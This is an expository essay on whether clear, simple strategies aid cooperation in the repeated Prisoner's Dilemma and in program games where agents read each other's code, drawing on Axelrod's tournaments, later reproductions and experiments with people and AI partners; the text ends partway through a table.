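# Clear strategies and verifiable code: does simplicity help agents cooperate when they can read each other's programs?

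## What did Axelrod mean by clarity, and what replaces it when programs read each other's code?

Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Researchers in the field mostly ask when such programs will cooperate. Their standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which self-interest leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod advised people who play this game repeatedly with the same partner to be easy to understand, after a simple strategy called tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments. The players in those tournaments could observe only each other's moves. Programs that read source code have far more information, and it is not obvious what being easy to understand means for them, or whether it still helps.

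### The dilemma and tit-for-tat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used the following payoffs, with the first player's points first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

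Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. Against a defector it earns 1 instead of 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and two players who both see this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. (The definition also requires that mutual cooperation beat taking turns at exploiting each other. It does here, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5.)

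Playing the game repeatedly can change the result, but not if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Since defection in the last round is certain, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation therefore needs an end that neither player can foresee. Axelrod represented this with a number *w* between 0 and 1, the value of the next move relative to the current one. It accounts for both the chance that the players will not meet again and their preference for earlier payoffs. If *w* is 0.9, getting 3 points every round is worth a total of 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30.

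Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. When *w* is 0.9, an opponent who always cooperates with it earns 30. One who always defects earns 5 on the first move and 1 on every later move, which comes to 14. One who alternates between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which comes to about 26. Axelrod proved that if neither constant defection nor alternation beats steady cooperation, no other strategy does, because tit-for-tat's response depends only on the opponent's previous move. Alternation is harder to deter than constant defection. It does no better than steady cooperation when 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5/(1 − *w*²), which simplifies to 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is therefore a best reply to tit-for-tat whenever *w* is at least 2/3.

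### The argument for clarity

Axelrod reported his first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) and the second in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). In the book that followed, he attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties: it is nice (never the first to defect), it retaliates at once when the opponent defects, it forgives after a single retaliation, and it is clear. The first three describe how a strategy treats its opponent, while clarity describes what the opponent can find out about the strategy by playing against it.

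Axelrod argued that clarity helps because an attentive opponent soon notices that tit-for-tat answers each defection with one defection and cooperation with cooperation. The opponent can then predict the reply to its next move, do the sum above, and find that cooperating earns it more points. So it cooperates out of self-interest, and tit-for-tat collects its 3 points a round. Axelrod named three conditions for this: the possibility of meeting tit-for-tat must be salient to other players, they must find it easy to recognize, and once they recognize it, they must easily see that they cannot exploit it.

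Clarity helps only if the opponent looks for a pattern, has enough rounds left to use it, and can change course. It doesn't help against a program that plays the same sequence whatever the other player does. It also can't fix a bad policy, because it only helps the opponent see the incentive to cooperate, which has to come from retaliation and forgiveness. A strategy that always cooperates is even easier to read than tit-for-tat, but the best reply to it is to defect every time.

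In chess, one side's loss is the other's gain, so a player benefits from hiding his plans to make his opponent play less efficiently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player benefits from the other's cooperation, and the other has no reason to cooperate if he cannot see what he will gain from it. A chess player can also safely assume that his opponent will make the most dangerous reply, but someone who expects the worst in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma will defect, meet defection in return, and take this as proof that he was right.

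Axelrod therefore advised players, "Don't be too clever". Many of the elaborate tournament entries tried to infer what sort of opponent they faced and maximize their own score against it, but their inferences were often wrong. One entry, DOWNING, kept running estimates of how often its opponent cooperated after DOWNING cooperated and how often after DOWNING defected. If the two estimates were close, it classed the opponent as unresponsive and defected. With no data at the start, it set both estimates to one half, so it defected on its first two moves, and many opponents punished it for that. DOWNING finished tenth in the first tournament. Axelrod found that it would have won by a large margin with more optimistic starting estimates.

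Axelrod thought the deeper fault was that such programs treated the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can rely on past rainfall, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. But an opponent reacts to a program's moves, and those reactions become part of the evidence. Complexity also made some entries impossible for opponents to understand. These entries mixed chance and calculation in ways that no opponent could distinguish from random play, and nobody has a reason to cooperate with a player who seems to be choosing at random.

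The game theorist Ken Binmore disputed that clarity matters. Reviewing *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod's 1997 sequel, he replied that cooperation can evolve as long as a new strategy can recognize a copy of itself. That is a much weaker requirement, since a strategy could meet it even if no other player could understand it. They were partly answering different questions. Binmore was explaining how a cooperative strategy spreads through a population, where it can prosper by meeting copies of itself. Axelrod's argument is about getting a player who follows some other strategy to cooperate, and recognizing copies doesn't help with that. The disagreement applies almost unchanged to programs that read each other's code, because the earliest cooperative program in that literature works by recognizing copies of itself.

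### Games between programs that read each other

Axelrod assumed that players cannot bind themselves to a strategy or know what the other is about to do, because he wanted to study the dilemma in its hardest form. They have only the history of play. A program game drops both assumptions. Each player submits a program that receives the other's source code as input and then returns a single action. The submitted code binds its owner to a strategy, and the other program can read it.

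Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built the idea on John von Neumann's observation from the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. He asked which pairs of programs would be stable. Let U₁(p, q) be the first player's payoff when the first player submits p and the second submits q. A pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p, and the matching condition holds for the second player. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, since neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

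The definition makes sense only if every program stops and returns an action, whatever code it reads. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a small programming language without loops. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restricts the players to a set of programs that all halt when run on one another.

Tennenholtz's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a one-line program: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect. Later papers call this copy-checking program CliqueBot. When both players submit it, the two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the copy-checking program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 point if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, and either is worse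 than 3. The same holds for the other player, so the pair is an equilibrium, and it produces mutual cooperation in a game played once, with no future rounds in which to punish anyone.

Researchers have discovered this program several times. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists four descriptions of it, by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004).

Cooperation is only one of the stable outcomes. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because each defects whatever code it reads, so neither player can gain by switching programs. Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can produce any outcome of the players' strategies that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to, which is 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists had known a similar result for repeated games, the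 folk theorem, since the early 1950s, and Binmore complained that Axelrod's admirers credited him with discovering what it already implied. In both settings, cooperation can be stable, but a player still needs a way to find out whether a given opponent is playing a cooperative strategy, and Axelrod's answer to that problem was clarity.

### From watching moves to reading code

A player's moves show only how its strategy responds to the play so far. An opponent that cooperates every round sees the same moves from tit-for-tat, from a program that always cooperates, and from one that cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. The opponent can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation with the third program. Source code specifies the reply to every possible move, including moves that nobody will make, so a reader with enough time and skill can learn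 all the replies before play begins, at no risk.

A player in the repeated game learns about its opponent by playing rounds, some of which lose it points. In the program game, it learns by reading the opponent's code. This takes computing time and skill, and if the analysis fails, there is no second round in which to make up for it. A conditional cooperator is a program that cooperates only if its check of the opponent succeeds. It defects against opponents that would exploit it, but also against cooperative ones whose code it cannot understand. An agent that intends to cooperate can therefore lose 3 points just because its code is hard to read.

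Axelrod's opponent learns during play and adjusts its later moves, but in the program game the players have already committed to fixed programs. The outcome therefore depends on what one program can establish about another before both act. A program is legible if others can establish, correctly and with little effort, how it will act towards them. Legibility is the broad counterpart of clarity, and it comes in degrees. Duclaux and colleagues point out that one deployed AI system may be able to question another without seeing its internal workings, or may know little more than that both belong to the same family of models. Their framework reduces to the program game when there is full information about the other program, and to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma when there is none.

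### Three candidates for the counterpart

Axelrod never equated clarity with brevity, though brevity is the most obvious feature that might make a program legible. A program that consists of the single instruction "defect" leaves nothing to misread, and tit-for-tat was the simplest entry in both tournaments. But the contestants' programs did not see one another's code, and in the second tournament short programs scored no better on average than long ones. Axelrod's own RANDOM entry, which cooperated or defected with equal probability, needed hardly any code but had no pattern to find.

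A program can also be legible because it is analyzable: its structure lets a reader work out what it will do, whatever its length. If a program has a thousand if-then branches and no loops, a reader can follow each branch to its end and see which action it returns. The third possibility is standard code, which both sides agreed on before the game. If two players agree to submit the same copy-checking program, each program only has to check that the other's text matches its own, without interpreting it.

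A program can have any one of these features and lack the others. A one-line program could say "cooperate if every even number above 2 with at most a hundred digits is the sum of two primes, and otherwise defect". It is certain to stop eventually, but a reader without a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would have to run a search that no computer could finish. Analyzable code may fail to match a standard. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan that an extra space in one copy breaks the copy-checking scheme, although any human reader would see that the two programs mean the same thing. A standard may also be opaque. Two companies could deploy the same file of billions of neural-network weights and confirm in seconds that their copies are identical, without either having any idea how the network would treat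 an unfamiliar program.

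## Do clear strategies still win repeated-game tournaments?

Axelrod's case for clarity rests on tit-for-tat's record in his two tournaments. Researchers have since rerun one of them thousands of times and entered tit-for-tat in much larger tournaments, where it usually finishes well behind the leaders. Whether these results count against clarity depends on what the tournaments could measure.

### Tit-for-tat's first win

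In the first tournament, 14 programs and RANDOM each played all the others and a copy of themselves. Every game lasted 200 moves, which the contestants knew when they wrote their programs. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points a game, and the runner-up averaged 500. The eight programs that Axelrod classed as nice took the first eight places, and the eighth averaged 71 points more than the ninth.

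Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, asked how far this result depended on the format. They took the published scores, divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and sent the winner of each group to a final. They computed the outcome for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of these tournaments. The original runner-up won 30%, and the program that had finished sixth won 25%.

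The margins in those upsets were tiny. In its game with tit-for-tat, the runner-up scored 600 points and tit-for-tat scored 595. These scores fit 198 rounds of mutual cooperation (594 points each), then a defection by the runner-up (5 points to 0), then one round of mutual defection (1 point each). The sixth-placed program had the same scores against tit-for-tat. Both programs would also have scored 600 by cooperating throughout, so defecting at the end gained them nothing and left tit-for-tat with 5 points fewer. In one of the finals that Rapoport and colleagues describe, the winner finished one point ahead of tit-for-tat, on a total of almost 1,800. This tactic also works only if a program has information about which moves are the last, which Axelrod withheld in the second tournament.

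They also ranked the programs by how many opponents each one outscored, which puts tit-for-tat last because it can never outscore an opponent. But outscoring opponents is a different aim from earning points, and in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the ranking by opponents outscored and the ranking by points had a correlation of −0.45.

Tit-for-tat gained much of its lead over the other nice programs in games against two lower-ranked entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers because they largely decided the order at the top. One of them was DOWNING, the program that estimated how its opponent responded to its moves. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against DOWNING and the runner-up scored 601, while the other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309. Since DOWNING was designed to model its opponent, these scores are the closest thing in the tournament to a test of clarity. They are weak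 evidence, though, because the runner-up was more elaborate than tit-for-tat and got just as much cooperation, and tit-for-tat's advantage over the other six may have come from how quickly it forgave DOWNING's opening defections.

### Rerunning the second tournament

Axelrod published an analysis of the first tournament before he held the second, and the 62 entrants could use it when they wrote their programs. Tit-for-tat won again in a field of 63, which included RANDOM.

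No copy of the first tournament's code survives. *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (Un peu de math, 2019) recounts an attempt to rebuild it from Axelrod's descriptions, which did not reproduce his results. The Fortran code of the second tournament's entries is still online. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got it running on modern computers with one repair and small changes for today's compilers (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). In tit-for-tat's program, a single instruction implements the strategy.

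Axelrod drew five game lengths at random in advance and used the same five for every pair of programs. His paper lists only four (63, 77, 151 and 308 moves), but it gives the average as 151, so the fifth must have been 156. He ran the tournament once. Some entries choose moves at random, so the result of a single run depends partly on luck. Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times.

Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry (k42r in the Fortran file) won about 31%, so Borufsen could easily have won in 1980 with different random numbers. His program normally plays much like tit-for-tat, but has extra rules for escaping mutual defection and stretches in which the two sides take turns defecting. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and switches to defection if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative.

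| Program | Rank in 1980 | Rank in the reproduction | Average points per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 2.878 |
| Borufsen (k42r) | 3 | 2 | 2.861 |
| Adams | 5 | 3 | 2.826 |
| Cave | 4 | 4 | 2.826 |
| Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.791 |

Most programs finished within three places of their original rank. The one large exception near the top was Danny Champion's entry, which fell from second to twelfth. It cooperates for ten moves and plays tit-for-tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected and the opponent's cooperation rate is below both 60% and a number the program draws at random.

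Champion's program counts the opponent's cooperative moves, but the code never set this count to zero at the start of a game. The count began at zero in the first game, but in later games it could begin with whatever the previous game had left, which would make the new opponent look more cooperative than it was. Knight and colleagues corrected the error, and the repaired program finished twelfth. They could not tell whether the error had affected the 1980 result, because it would not have arisen if Axelrod ran each game separately. He may also have used a version of the program that no longer exists. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two results, because the repaired program beat the second- and third-ranked programs in only one of the 25,000 runs.

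The new ranking matters for the argument about simplicity because an elaborate program is a close second in the reproduction. In 1980, tit-for-tat and a fairly short, forgiving program took the top two places. Even then, program length, which Axelrod listed for each entry, had no clear relation to rank.

### Tit-for-tat in larger fields

The reproduction also shows how well the 1980 field suited tit-for-tat. The programs cooperated on 75% of their moves on average, and the leading ones almost always cooperated with one another. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the published report on the first tournament. Many entrants had read about tit-for-tat and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with programs like it.

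They then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took these from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which contains 209 strategies that were not in the original field. They tried every way of adding one, two, three or four of them, which produced more than 78 million fields.

| Strategies added | Fields that tit-for-tat wins | Fields that Borufsen's program wins |
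|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

(The 85% is a share of 209 different fields, whereas the earlier 63% is a share of repeated runs of the same field, so the two figures don't show that a newcomer helps tit-for-tat.)

Tit-for-tat usually keeps its place when a few new programs are added, because most of its opponents are still the original ones. When all 209 new programs joined, for a field of 272, the best of the 1980 entries was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place, and tit-for-tat ranked lower. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight concluded that the original field was unusually favorable to tit-for-tat and that it is a mistake to generalize from that field.

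Errors hurt tit-for-tat too. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection on the next move, the first copies it on the move after that, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. Each averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues reran the 1980 entries with a 1% chance that each move would flip, Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. They note that this test is somewhat unfair, since many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known errors could happen.

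Machine learning produced most of the strategies that took over the top places. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained several types of program to score as many points as possible against the strategies in the library. For most types they used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best performers in each generation and makes altered copies of them. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the first eleven places, and tit-for-tat won none of the runs.

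The winner was a lookup table with a fixed move for each of 64 possible situations, defined by the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Like the other leading strategies, it never defects first. It cooperates steadily with strong opponents and exploits weak ones. Tit-for-tat can't exploit weak opponents, and the library contains many of them.

These results are partly due to Harper and colleagues training the strategies against many of the opponents they later met in the tournament, which came from the same library. Most of the strategies were trained on an earlier version of the library that lacked a few of the later opponents. The lookup table also finished first in the field of 272, which included the 63 Fortran programs. That was a somewhat harder test, though the library already had its own versions of some of those programs.

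Training also helped very simple strategies. The one that placed tenth uses only the previous round and consists of four probabilities of cooperating. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates about half the time after the opponent has exploited it, never cooperates after exploiting the opponent, and cooperates about 12% of the time after mutual defection. It averaged 2.90 points a move, compared with 2.96 for the lookup table and 2.86 for the best strategy designed by a person. Fitting a strategy to the opponents it would meet helped more than making it more complex.

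### What the largest study measured

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, wanted advice that did not depend on one choice of opponents. They made 11,400 random selections of 3 to 195 strategies from the 195 in the library and ran four tournaments with each, 45,600 in total: a standard one, one with errors, one in which each game could end after any move with a fixed probability, and one with both errors and uncertain endings. They scored a strategy in each tournament by the fraction of its rivals that finished ahead of it, from 0 for first place to 1 for last, and compared strategies by their median scores.

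Harper and colleagues had trained ten of the top fifteen strategies in the standard tournaments, and the best had a median normalized rank of 0.007. Tit-for-tat was not in the top fifteen for any of the four tournament types. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gives tit-for-tat's median in standard tournaments as 0.34. About a third of its rivals finished ahead of it in a typical tournament, which is a respectable result for a rule that looks back one move.

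No strategy did well under all conditions. With an error rate of up to 10%, DBS, a strategy designed to cope with errors, performed best and won at least half of the tournaments it entered. The length of the games mattered just as much. Glynatsi and Knight found that strategies that mostly defect took the top places when the chance of a game ending after each move rose above about 10%. The calculation with *w* in the previous section implies that cooperation is still the best reply to tit-for-tat until that chance reaches one third. But few opponents in a mixed field play tit-for-tat, and in a short game a defector can score its 5 points against a cooperative opponent and face little retaliation.

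Glynatsi and colleagues replaced Axelrod's advice with five recommendations. A player should be nice when games are long or free of errors. It should retaliate promptly in short games and be generous when moves can go wrong. It should be a little envious, meaning ready to exploit an opponent that allows it. It should adapt to the other players. It can also be clever, which Axelrod warned against.

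Most of this advice comes from quantities the researchers could compute from the moves. They recorded how often a strategy cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, compared its overall cooperation rate with the tournament average, and measured how closely its play resembled a known family of extortionate strategies. In standard tournaments, strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank higher, and those that cooperated after mutual defection tended to rank lower.

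These quantities did not include clarity or cleverness. The advice on cleverness is based mainly on which strategies finished at the top. The closest proxy for complexity was memory use, the share of past rounds that a strategy consults. Strategies that used more memory tended to rank slightly better, but the correlation was only about 0.1. Whether a strategy used chance had almost no relation to its rank, even though random moves make a pattern harder to recognize.

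How much memory a strategy uses is a poor guide to how clear it is. Fool Me Once, a strategy in the library, cooperates until the opponent's second defection and then defects for the rest of the game. It has to keep count over the whole game, but its rule fits in one sentence. The trained strategy with four probabilities needs to remember only the previous round, but an opponent would have to watch many rounds to estimate those probabilities. A direct measure of clarity might be the number of rounds an observer needs before it can reliably predict a strategy's moves. None of these tournament studies measured clarity directly.

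Part of the reason may be that later summaries of Axelrod replaced clarity with other properties. Glynatsi and colleagues list four of his suggestions, the last of which is to avoid being too clever. Knight and colleagues list simplicity, by which they mean being easy to understand and implement. A strategy can be clever about whom it exploits and still be easy to read, so its success is little evidence of whether readability helps.

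Glynatsi and colleagues also offer an explanation of tit-for-tat's early success that doesn't depend on clarity. The winners in most of their tournaments cooperated about as often as the average player. Tit-for-tat copies its opponents, so its cooperation rate is close to the average whichever strategies it faces, and it rarely cooperates with a player that is defecting. It would therefore score well even if no opponent worked out what it was doing.

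### Recognition without clarity

Some programs have done very well by being recognizable only to their teammates. In the 2004 tournament, held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, the organizers let each competitor submit more than one program, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60. Their programs recognized one another by a handshake, a prearranged sequence of opening moves, and then worked together to raise the score of a chosen member. A program that defects while its partner keeps cooperating earns 5 points a move, more than it could earn through mutual cooperation. The team's programs took the top three places, as Glynatsi and Knight recount. Critics objected that the two prisoners in the dilemma are not supposed to communicate.

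The Southampton team designed its handshake, but handshakes can also arise without a designer. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) studied 164 strategies in small populations of up to 14 players. At each step, one player reproduces, with a probability proportional to its score, and its offspring replaces a random player, until everyone plays the same strategy. They also trained three new strategies to take over populations in which they started as half of the players.

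Two of the three developed handshakes, although the training did not specify any. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects, and it goes on to cooperate if its opponent has made the same three moves. When TF2 meets a copy of itself, both cooperate once, defect twice, and cooperate from then on. A handshake has to include a defection, because an opening of only cooperative moves would not distinguish a copy from any other nice strategy. When two copies of TF1 meet, each loses only 2 points to the handshake, by earning 1 point instead of 3 on the third move.

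Handshakes made these strategies very hard to displace. In a population of 14, a single newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage would fail to take over in 93% of cases. Averaged over all the newcomers in the study, TF1 held out in 99.7% of cases and TF2 in 99.5%. Only Collective Strategy, which a researcher had designed around a handshake, did better. The same strategies were much weaker as newcomers, because a lone player has no copies to meet. The best invader was a trained strategy that never defects first, which took over in 21% of cases, while TF1 ranked 46th.

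This supports Binmore's argument that a cooperative strategy can hold its place in a population by recognizing copies of itself. It doesn't support the broader idea that a strategy benefits from being clear to every opponent. TF1 opens with two cooperative moves and a defection, and nothing in that sequence shows other strategies which reply would lead to cooperation. Only one other strategy in the study reached cooperation with TF1, and it took about 20 rounds.

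A handshake is also imperfect evidence that two programs are the same. Collective Strategy cooperates with a different program called Handshake only because both open with the same two moves. Errors may also be a problem, since one wrong move in the opening can make a copy look like a different program. Of the strategies the authors trained, only the third was trained with errors, and it developed no handshake. But its population was smaller and its program had half as many states, so errors may not have been the cause.

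### Opponents that cannot understand

Clarity can help only against an opponent that looks for a pattern and changes its behavior in response, and almost no tournament entry does this. Most follow one fixed rule for the whole game. Even a responsive rule, such as Borufsen's, which checks the opponent's cooperation rate every 25 moves, reacts only to the moves. Borufsen's program would treat a very complicated program the same as tit-for-tat if both made the same moves.

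A strategy playing against fixed programs can therefore gain from niceness, retaliation and forgiveness, which all show up in its moves, but it gains almost nothing from being understood. So tit-for-tat's middling rank in the larger tournaments is weak evidence against clarity, and its two victories are equally weak evidence in favor. Entrants in the second tournament did understand tit-for-tat, and many wrote programs to suit it, but they had learned about it from Axelrod's report before play began. His argument concerns opponents who recognize a strategy by playing against it.

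A few programs do try to learn how their opponent behaves. DOWNING was an early attempt, and *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Prentner, 2020) describes a more successful one called PREDICTOR. It estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, looks two moves ahead and chooses the move with the higher expected total. In a sample game against tit-for-tat, it mostly defected at first, then alternated between cooperation and defection, and finally settled into steady cooperation, which is roughly the course Axelrod predicted for an attentive opponent. PREDICTOR won its tournament, and tit-for-tat came fifth out of ten. All nine of PREDICTOR's opponents used rules that depend on the previous round at most, the only kind it could represent, so the tournament did not test how it would play against an opponent too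 complicated for it to learn.

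## Does being recognizable make opponents cooperate?

Testing Axelrod's argument requires opponents that can change how they play in response to what they learn, such as people, learning algorithms and language models. In his argument, the opponent first works out which strategy it faces, then cooperates because cooperation earns it more. But an opponent may misread tit-for-tat, or identify it correctly and still defect.

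### People who know the strategy

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told players which strategy they faced, so players didn't have to work it out. In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against a program that used Grim, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects from then on. Players had to pass a quiz on the strategy before they started. In every round, the screen showed them the program's move before they chose their own.

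Mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points, mutual defection earned 30, and defecting against a cooperator earned 120. If *w* is the chance of another round, cooperating throughout earns 75/(1 − *w*) points on average, and defecting from the start earns 120 + 30*w*/(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is one half. A player who wants points should cooperate in every round if *w* is higher than that, and defect in every round if it is lower.

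Players who knew the strategy responded strongly to this incentive. Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% when *w* was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments, in which people played each other, a rise from 46% to 56% for beginners and from 16% to 63% for players who had already played 25 games.

The second step was still unreliable. When *w* was 0.4, more than half of each group cooperated in the first round, although defecting would have earned them more. About half of the players cooperated at least once after defecting, which can only lose points against Grim. Some cooperated for a while and then defected in a round they apparently guessed would be the last. Only two students and one online worker made the best choice in all 48 decisions.

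### People who have to work it out

When experimenters hide the strategy, people cooperate with tit-for-tat much less than its logic would suggest. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* describes an experiment in which each participant played ten rounds with each of 20 partners, some of whom always defected while the others played tit-for-tat. Participants cooperated with the tit-for-tat partners 58% of the time when they made up four fifths of the partners, and 48.5% of the time when they made up one fifth. This difference fits Axelrod's first condition for clarity, that the possibility of meeting tit-for-tat must be salient. So does an experiment by Andreoni and Miller (1993), which Duffy and colleagues summarize: people cooperated more when they knew they had a higher chance of facing a tit-for-tat program.

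Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play seven repeated games against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. Participants knew that their partner was an AI chatbot but not how it would play. The model cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, and tit-for-tat described its play best of the six strategies the researchers considered. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Against a tit-for-tat player, steady cooperation would earn 150 points on average, and constant defection 105. Yet participants who could not communicate with the model cooperated in only 49% of rounds, and the researchers estimated with a statistical model that 40% of them were unconditional defectors. As they gained experience, mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

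A cooperation rate doesn't show whether players have recognized a strategy, because trial and error can produce the same behavior. *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation* reports an experiment in which rats played the game in a maze, with food pellets for the better outcomes and tail pinches for the worse ones. The experimenters moved a second rat according to tit-for-tat. From the second session on, the rats cooperated about 60% of the time, which the researchers compare to the rates for people facing tit-for-tat. A rat can learn that one arm of a maze leads to better results without understanding the rule behind them. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, the quiz established that players could say what strategy they faced. Where the strategy was hidden, cooperation rates alone can't show whether players recognized it.

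### Announcing a strategy

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, participants who could chat with GPT-5.2 before the first round of each game cooperated in 84% of rounds, compared with 49% without chat. Chatting before every round raised the rate by less than one percentage point more. They suggest that one exchange was enough because the model was predictable, in that it followed the rule it had stated and rarely defected first, so later conversations had little to repair.

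This is good evidence that a model can reveal its strategy faster by talking than through its moves alone. But participants also used the chat to make promises of their own, and they nearly always kept the ones to cooperate. Some of the increase may have come from those promises.

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) had earlier introduced an algorithm that announces its plans. It was built on S++, which chooses among a set of ready-made strategies. S++ keeps a target for its average score, picks a strategy that could reach it, follows that strategy for several rounds, and then adjusts the target based on the result. S++ did better than 24 other algorithms across a wide range of repeated games. But when it played people in four games, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds.

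Their new version, S#, can also send messages from a fixed list before each round. The messages describe what its current strategy will do, and S# takes the partner's proposals into account when it chooses its next strategy. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, through software that hid whether the partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and S# and between pairs of people. The messages were not binding, but S# usually did what it had announced, while many of the people broke some of their commitments.

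S# both sends and responds to messages, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of announcing a plan. Crandall and colleagues also tested an earlier version that sent messages but ignored the replies. In a game where two players take turns choosing blocks, its announcements alone substantially raised how much it earned when playing with people.

S# shows that an agent can be clear without being simple. Its method of switching between strategies would be hard to infer from its moves, but each strategy follows a plan that fits in a short message, and a partner needs to know only the current plan.

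### Disclosing that the partner is a machine

An agent can also be open about what it is, as distinct from how it will play. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, without messages, with either another person or S++. The experimenters told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite, to separate the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of what people believed about the partner.

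Across participants given true and false descriptions of their partner, S++ drew slightly more cooperation than people did, 46% against 41%. But participants cooperated less when they believed they were playing a machine. Disclosing that S++ was a machine lowered cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, more than its advantage over people. The belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even when the partner had made the same moves. The gap remained after fifty rounds, and also among another 190 participants who were told that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human.

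The penalty probably also affected how the machine played. S++ lowers its target when its partner defects, and with a lower target it does less to reach mutual cooperation. Its target fell further when people knew it was a machine.

Telling people that they face a machine doesn't tell them whether it will retaliate or forgive, so they have to rely on their assumptions about machines. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues similarly distinguish between machines being transparent about how they think and about who they are. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that the penalty can disappear when the machine explains itself. With chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than other participants did with a human partner, though the difference was only borderline significant. Communication alone can't be credited, because the two experiments took place seven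 years apart and used different machines. Anwar and Georgalos also had no group of people playing each other without chat, so they can't say whether a penalty would have appeared without it.

### Why a recognizable strategy leads a learner

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) give the clearest account of Axelrod's second step. They call an algorithm a follower if it looks for the best reply to its opponent's behavior, assuming that its own moves won't change that behavior. Their followers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how many points each action will bring in the long run and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. A leader sticks to a strategy chosen with the follower's response in mind.

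They compared two leaders. One, called Godfather, plays tit-for-tat in both games below. The other, Bully, always plays the action that earns it the most when the follower makes its best reply. In the second game, Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and cooperating means giving way. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a lone defector gets 3.5 and the player who gives way gets 1.5.

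| Game | Leader | Follower's average if it always cooperates | Follower's average if it always defects | Leader's average against the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
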